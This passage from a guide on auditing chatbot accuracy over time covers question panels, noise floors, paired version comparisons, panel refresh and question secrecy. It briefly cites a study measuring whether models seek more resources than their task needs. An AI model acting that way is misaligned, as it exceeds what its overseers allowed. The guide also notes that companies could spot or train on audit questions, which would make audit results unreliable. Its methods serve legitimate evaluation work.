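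The researchers divided the questions by whether the campaign should affect the answers. It should not affect the answers to 158 of them, such as questions about the date of the election or a candidate's voting record before 2024. The answers to the other 415, such as questions about which controversies a candidate faced, could change with events. If only the second group's answers change, the news is a likely cause. If answers in both groups change on the same day, the system has probably changed.

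To compare so many answers, the researchers used a program to convert each one into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the same model's average answer to that prompt over the whole period. Most of the time the distances only fluctuated, but they jumped and stayed at a new level around September 3, September 24 and October 2.

Only the October jump has a clear explanation. It appeared only in GPT-4o's answers, and OpenAI had just switched the general name "gpt-4o" from its May version to its August version. The September 3 jump affected several Claude and GPT models at once. Two competing companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, so the cause may have been in the researchers' setup. They began using a different Perplexity model on September 3, and may have altered something else in their program at the same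 time. But Gemini's answers didn't jump, so this is only a guess. An auditor can reduce such doubts by logging every change to the testing software and sending a few questions through a second, separate program.

The division of the questions also worked less neatly than planned. Around September 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed abruptly, but only on the questions that follow events. The model had no web access, so the news couldn't have caused this. A change in the system can evidently affect some subjects and leave others alone, and an auditor could mistake that for an effect of the news. Testing a model without search alongside one with search, as Cen and colleagues did, makes this mistake easier to avoid.

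The September 3 jump changed the wording of some answers without making them more accurate. Before it, a typical answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet about how men and women would vote said that Kamala Harris was not the Democratic nominee. Afterward, a typical answer said that nobody had confirmed Harris and Trump as the nominees. Harris had won the nomination on August 5, so both answers were out of date.

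A series can also look stable because the answers were cut off too early. When the researchers connected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Google search, the jumps disappeared. To save money, they had limited every answer to 128 tokens, and many of the search-based answers ended while the model was still restating the question. Those openings looked much the same every day, regardless of what answer would have followed.

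### Daily questions and the noise floor

In 2026, Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes political balance. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, chatbots gave clearly inconsistent answers.

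A chatbot that answers a question wrong on Sunday and right on Monday has not necessarily changed. Suppose it gets the question wrong 30% of the time, at random. On any two consecutive days, it then has a 21% chance of being wrong first and right second (0.3 × 0.7), so this would happen about 14 times in ten weeks of daily testing. A long run of correct answers is better evidence of a change. If the company announced an update and the chatbot then answered correctly for the next 14 days, the probability of such a run without any change would be 0.7% (0.7¹⁴).

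Asking the same 22 questions every day is a good way to find out when an answer changed, but a poor way to estimate an overall error rate. Ten weeks give 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but most repeat the previous day's answer. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 1,540 answers give about as much information about the error rate as 43 independent answers.

The noise floor is how much repeated results differ when nothing in the system has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured it by testing each model against itself. The study used two small open models and many retrained copies of them. It measured tendencies, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs, rather than factual accuracy, but the same procedure works for any answers that can be scored.

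In one part of the study, 40 models or settings each went through 30 questions twice, with six wordings of each question. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs, although nothing had changed. On that test, a 3-point gain from one version to the next would not have been good evidence of improvement. A factual audit will have a different amount of variation between identical runs, so each auditor needs to measure it.

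In 2023, Chen and colleagues put about 1,500 opinion-poll questions to GPT-3.5 and found that 27% of its answers differed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Random variation could therefore explain only a small part of the 27%.

The noise also limits how small a change an audit can detect. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable change as the smallest one that a test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The usual margin of error accounts for 1.96 of these, and the remaining 0.84 gives the 80% chance. The minimum was about 3 points for a model that gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time, and 8 to 11 points for a less consistent model that did so about 63% of the time. Halving the minimum takes four times as many questions.

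An auditor who finds no change should publish how large a change the test could have missed. If the 90% interval for the difference between two versions runs from 1 point worse to 2.5 points better, the auditor can report that any change was probably smaller than 2.5 points in either direction, which is much more informative than "no significant difference".

Kaplan found that the same unmodified model scored up to 3 points differently on different servers, so it is best to test the old and new versions side by side. The model judge gave the same verdict 98.5% of the time when it marked the same replies again, so more questions would have helped more than a better judge. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, the overall score did not change, although two of the tendencies had clearly shifted. One of these shifts shrank from about 18 points to 12 in a second test with new questions.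 Such shrinkage is common when researchers follow up their most striking result, so an auditor who notices a big change on one topic should check it with fresh questions before announcing it.

### A paired comparison

Suppose an auditor asks the old and new versions of a chatbot the same 1,000 questions. The old one gets 120 wrong and the new one 100.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
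| **Old version right** | 850 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 70 |

The error rate has fallen from 12% to 10%. As in the comparison of an app with an API, only the questions on which the two versions differ affect the result. The earlier formula, with 50 questions that only the old version got wrong and 30 that only the new one did, gives

$$\frac{1.96}{1000}\sqrt{50 + 30 - \frac{(50-30)^2}{1000}} = 0.0175$$

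The margin of error is 1.75 points, so the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. The auditor can be fairly confident that the new version is better on questions like these, though perhaps only slightly.

Now suppose the auditor treats the two results as separate samples, as if each version had answered its own 1,000 questions:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{1000} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{1000}} = 0.0274$$

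The margin is now 2.7 points, and the interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7. Because the interval includes zero, the same data no longer show an improvement. The calculation for separate samples has to allow for one version getting harder questions by chance. In the paired test, both versions got the same questions, including the 70 that neither could answer. To match the paired test's precision with separate samples, the auditor would need about 2,460 questions for each version.

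The auditor shouldn't describe the 50 questions as repaired, because many of the 80 differences may be random. If two runs of the old version differ on 60 questions, about half in each direction, then most of the differences between the versions would probably have occurred without any update. Even then, the auditor could still report an improvement, because random differences on 60 questions would rarely produce a net gain of more than 15, and the actual gain was 20. If the new version varies as much as the old one, asking every question five times would reduce the margin from 1.75 points to about 1.1.

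Inconsistent marking also adds differences. If a model judge changes its verdict on 1.5% of answers when it marks them again, the results for about 15 of the 1,000 questions would differ even if both versions had given identical answers. People should therefore check the verdicts on the 80 questions whose results differ and on a sample of the other 920.

A small change in overall accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's accuracy on questions from an American medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At most 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4.0% from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, while 27.9% of its answers changed. If the 30 newly wrong answers in the example above were all about pensions, the chatbot would have become less reliable for pensioners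 even as its overall error rate fell. The auditor should publish the newly wrong answers by topic.

### Replacing questions without breaking the series

A question panel, a fixed set of questions that an auditor asks at intervals, gradually becomes less useful because the questions may appear in new models' training data and some of the answers become outdated.

Writing new questions every time avoids both problems. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes the study of news in six languages, in which researchers wrote 150 new questions a day. But results from different days are hard to compare, because the news leads to harder questions on some days than on others. Even if the questions were equally hard every day, the measured error rate of a chatbot that gets 12% wrong on average could differ by up to about 7 percentage points from one day to the next by chance.

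A better approach for a long series is to replace some of the questions in each round and have the same version of the chatbot answer both the old and the new ones once. Suppose a chatbot gets 12% of the original questions wrong in March and 10% in June. The June version also gets 14% of a new set wrong, so the new set is evidently 4 points harder. If the chatbot gets 13% of the new set wrong in September, the unadjusted series would be 12%, 10%, 13%, which looks like a setback. Subtracting the 4 points from the September figure gives 12%, 10%, 9%.

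The adjustment assumes that the gap in difficulty stays the same, and each adjustment adds uncertainty. If each has an independent margin of error of 1.5 points, four in a row have a combined margin of 3 points. Keeping some questions for many rounds therefore helps. The auditor should also decide in advance which questions to retire, or choose them at random. The panel would get harder each time if the auditor dropped questions that chatbots now answer correctly, and easier if the auditor dropped those they fail.

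How an auditor should handle an outdated fact depends on the question. "Who is the prime minister?" is still a good question after an election if the auditor updates the answer key, but there is no point in asking whether a minister will resign once the minister has gone. When Joe Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, Cen and colleagues kept their questions about him so that they could still compare answers over time, and added the same questions about Kamala Harris. However, voters were probably asking far less about Biden by then.

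Companies also withdraw old versions, so the auditor should test the old and new versions while both are available, over the same few days and with the same questions and settings. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept dated versions available for only a few months, so an auditor who waits may no longer be able to test the old one. With a consumer app, the company may replace the old version overnight. Daily testing is especially useful then, because the facts will have changed little between the last days before the switch and the first days after it.

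The auditor should keep the full text of every answer with its links, settings and date, as well as the answer key for that day. An auditor who later adopts a stricter rule or a different model judge can then re-mark the old answers, each against the key from its own date, so that the whole series is marked to the same standard.

Kaplan argues that using the same judge before and after a change also makes the judge's biases cancel out. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers from both versions, both measured error rates will be too high, but the difference between them will be nearly right. As the comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed, the biases don't cancel out if the judge is worse at marking one version's answers, so people should mark a sample from each version. A judge run by a company may also become unavailable, which is a good reason to choose one that the auditor can download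 and keep.

### How secret the questions should be

Publishing the questions and answers lets everyone check them, but companies can then train on them and chatbots can find them online. If chatbots do better on Full Fact's 22 questions in later rounds, part of the gain may come about because the questions were published.

An auditor can estimate this effect by dividing the panel into public and secret questions. Suppose the auditor randomly makes 500 questions public and keeps 500 secret, and a chatbot gets 12% of each group wrong. A year later it gets 7% of the public questions wrong and 11% of the secret ones. Its error rate has fallen by 4 points more on the public questions, which suggests that the company or the search engine has picked up the answers. If about 8% of the answers in each group changed between right and wrong, as in the paired example, the margin of error on this difference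 is 3.5 points. The improvement on the secret questions is the better guide to the improvement users see on questions the auditor never published.

Auditors can't keep their questions completely secret, because they have to send them to the company being tested. The company doesn't receive the answer key, but it could recognize a batch of questions that arrives from the same account every morning. Using several accounts and mixing in other questions makes this harder. New questions are safer still. For a 2023 programming test, Chen and colleagues chose the 50 latest easy problems on a practice website to reduce the chance that the models had seen the solutions in training.

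Too much secrecy does serious harm because outsiders can't check the results, as the dispute over prime numbers shows. Chen and colleagues published their questions and the models' replies, so Narayanan and Kapoor could see that every number was prime and run the missing half of the test. If Chen and colleagues had kept the questions secret to prevent leaks, the fall from 98% to 2% might have gone unchallenged. Cen and colleagues also published all their questions and answers. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises an "auditable" benchmark with results published in full, partly so that institutions can use them to hold companies to account.

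Publishing retired questions gives readers much of this benefit. In each round, the auditor can replace a random fifth of the secret questions and release the old ones with their answers and marks. Outsiders can then examine a fair sample of the panel, while companies learn only questions that no longer count. The auditor can also show an independent reviewer the full set under a confidentiality agreement, which helps when a company disputes a result based on questions still in use.

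To show that nobody altered the secret questions after seeing the results, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the questions and answer key before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but changing even one letter produces a different code. When the auditor releases the questions and answer key, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The auditor can also hash each question separately, adding random text to each file to prevent guessing, so that readers can check retired questions while the others stay secret.
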